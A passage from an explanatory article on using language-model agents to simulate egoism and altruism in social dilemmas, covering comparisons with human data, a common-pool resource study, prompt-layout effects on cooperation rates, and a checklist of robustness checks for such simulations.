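| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Grid, neighbours change each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, neighbours change each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages were roughly similar, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four settings, the model's agents differed from one another much less than people did. The agents also often reacted more strongly to their neighbours than people did, and on the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction from people. When the team made 20% of the agents choose at random, some of the results moved closer to the human data,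 but the agents' responses to their neighbours still didn't match.

The team chose the model using the first setting in the table, so the other three settings are a fairer test of how well it matches the averages. Even a good match on averages would not show how people would react to a new rule or punishment, because that depends on how individuals make decisions.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that the problem starts with how language models learn, because a model trained to predict text has nothing to gain or lose, and cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict. They tested 540 agents from three model families, in groups of four that drew on a shared stock for eight periods. In one condition, each agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to stay in the game, and 22% to 32% of these agents went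 bankrupt, depending on the model. None of the 540 agents planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, while about 30% of people free-ride in a somewhat similar experiment.

The agents' restraint helped nobody, although it looks altruistic. The prompt described a stock that could run out, but the program always granted requests in full and the stock could never collapse. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their environment therefore contained no real dilemma. This makes the experiment weak evidence that models lack interests, but it suggests that agents may respond to the story in a prompt and overlook the payoffs in the code. The argument about interests also matters mainly for claims about people. A Sugarscape agent has no feelings about its survival either, but we can still use it to study the effects of following an egoist's rule.

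### How much the wording matters

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same selfish character, a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff. The agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 seeds for each version of the prompt. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the character description was a bullet list instead of a paragraph. The layout changed the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

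These effects are very large. By comparison, altruistic characters in Phelps and Russell's experiments cooperated only 26 points more than selfish ones. Those experiments used different models and games, and Phelps and Russell varied their prompts to guard against formatting effects. But a study that used a single layout could easily mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of altruism. Other details mattered less. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

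Ye and colleagues want the amount of checking to depend on the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They also distinguish changes that ought to matter, such as who interacts with whom, from those that should not, such as whether the prompt uses bullet points. If a result holds only for certain patterns of interaction, researchers should limit their claim to those patterns, but a result that depends on bullet points may be an accident of the prompt. Because testing everything would be impractical, they ask researchers to report what they left untested.

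### Checks that would make a result persuasive

The following checks would make a simulation of egoism or altruism much more convincing:

1. State in advance whether the claim is about a doctrine's success by its own standard, the welfare of a group, the behaviour of AI agents or the behaviour of people.
2. Run simple scripted agents first, such as one that always takes the maximum and one that takes nothing, to confirm that each agent's choices really affect the others.
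3. Include cases where the helper loses more than the recipient gains, to tell pure altruists from utilitarians.
4. Change the objective of one agent while keeping the others the same, as well as changing the whole population.
5. Choose several measures before seeing the results, and report how each type of agent fared.
6. Code more than one version of each doctrine, and ask its defenders whether they recognise it.
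7. Run enough seeds to detect the differences that matter, and have another team write the program independently.
8. With language models, vary the wording and layout of the prompt and use several model families.
9. For claims about people, choose a model using one human experiment and test it on another, comparing individual decisions as well as averages.
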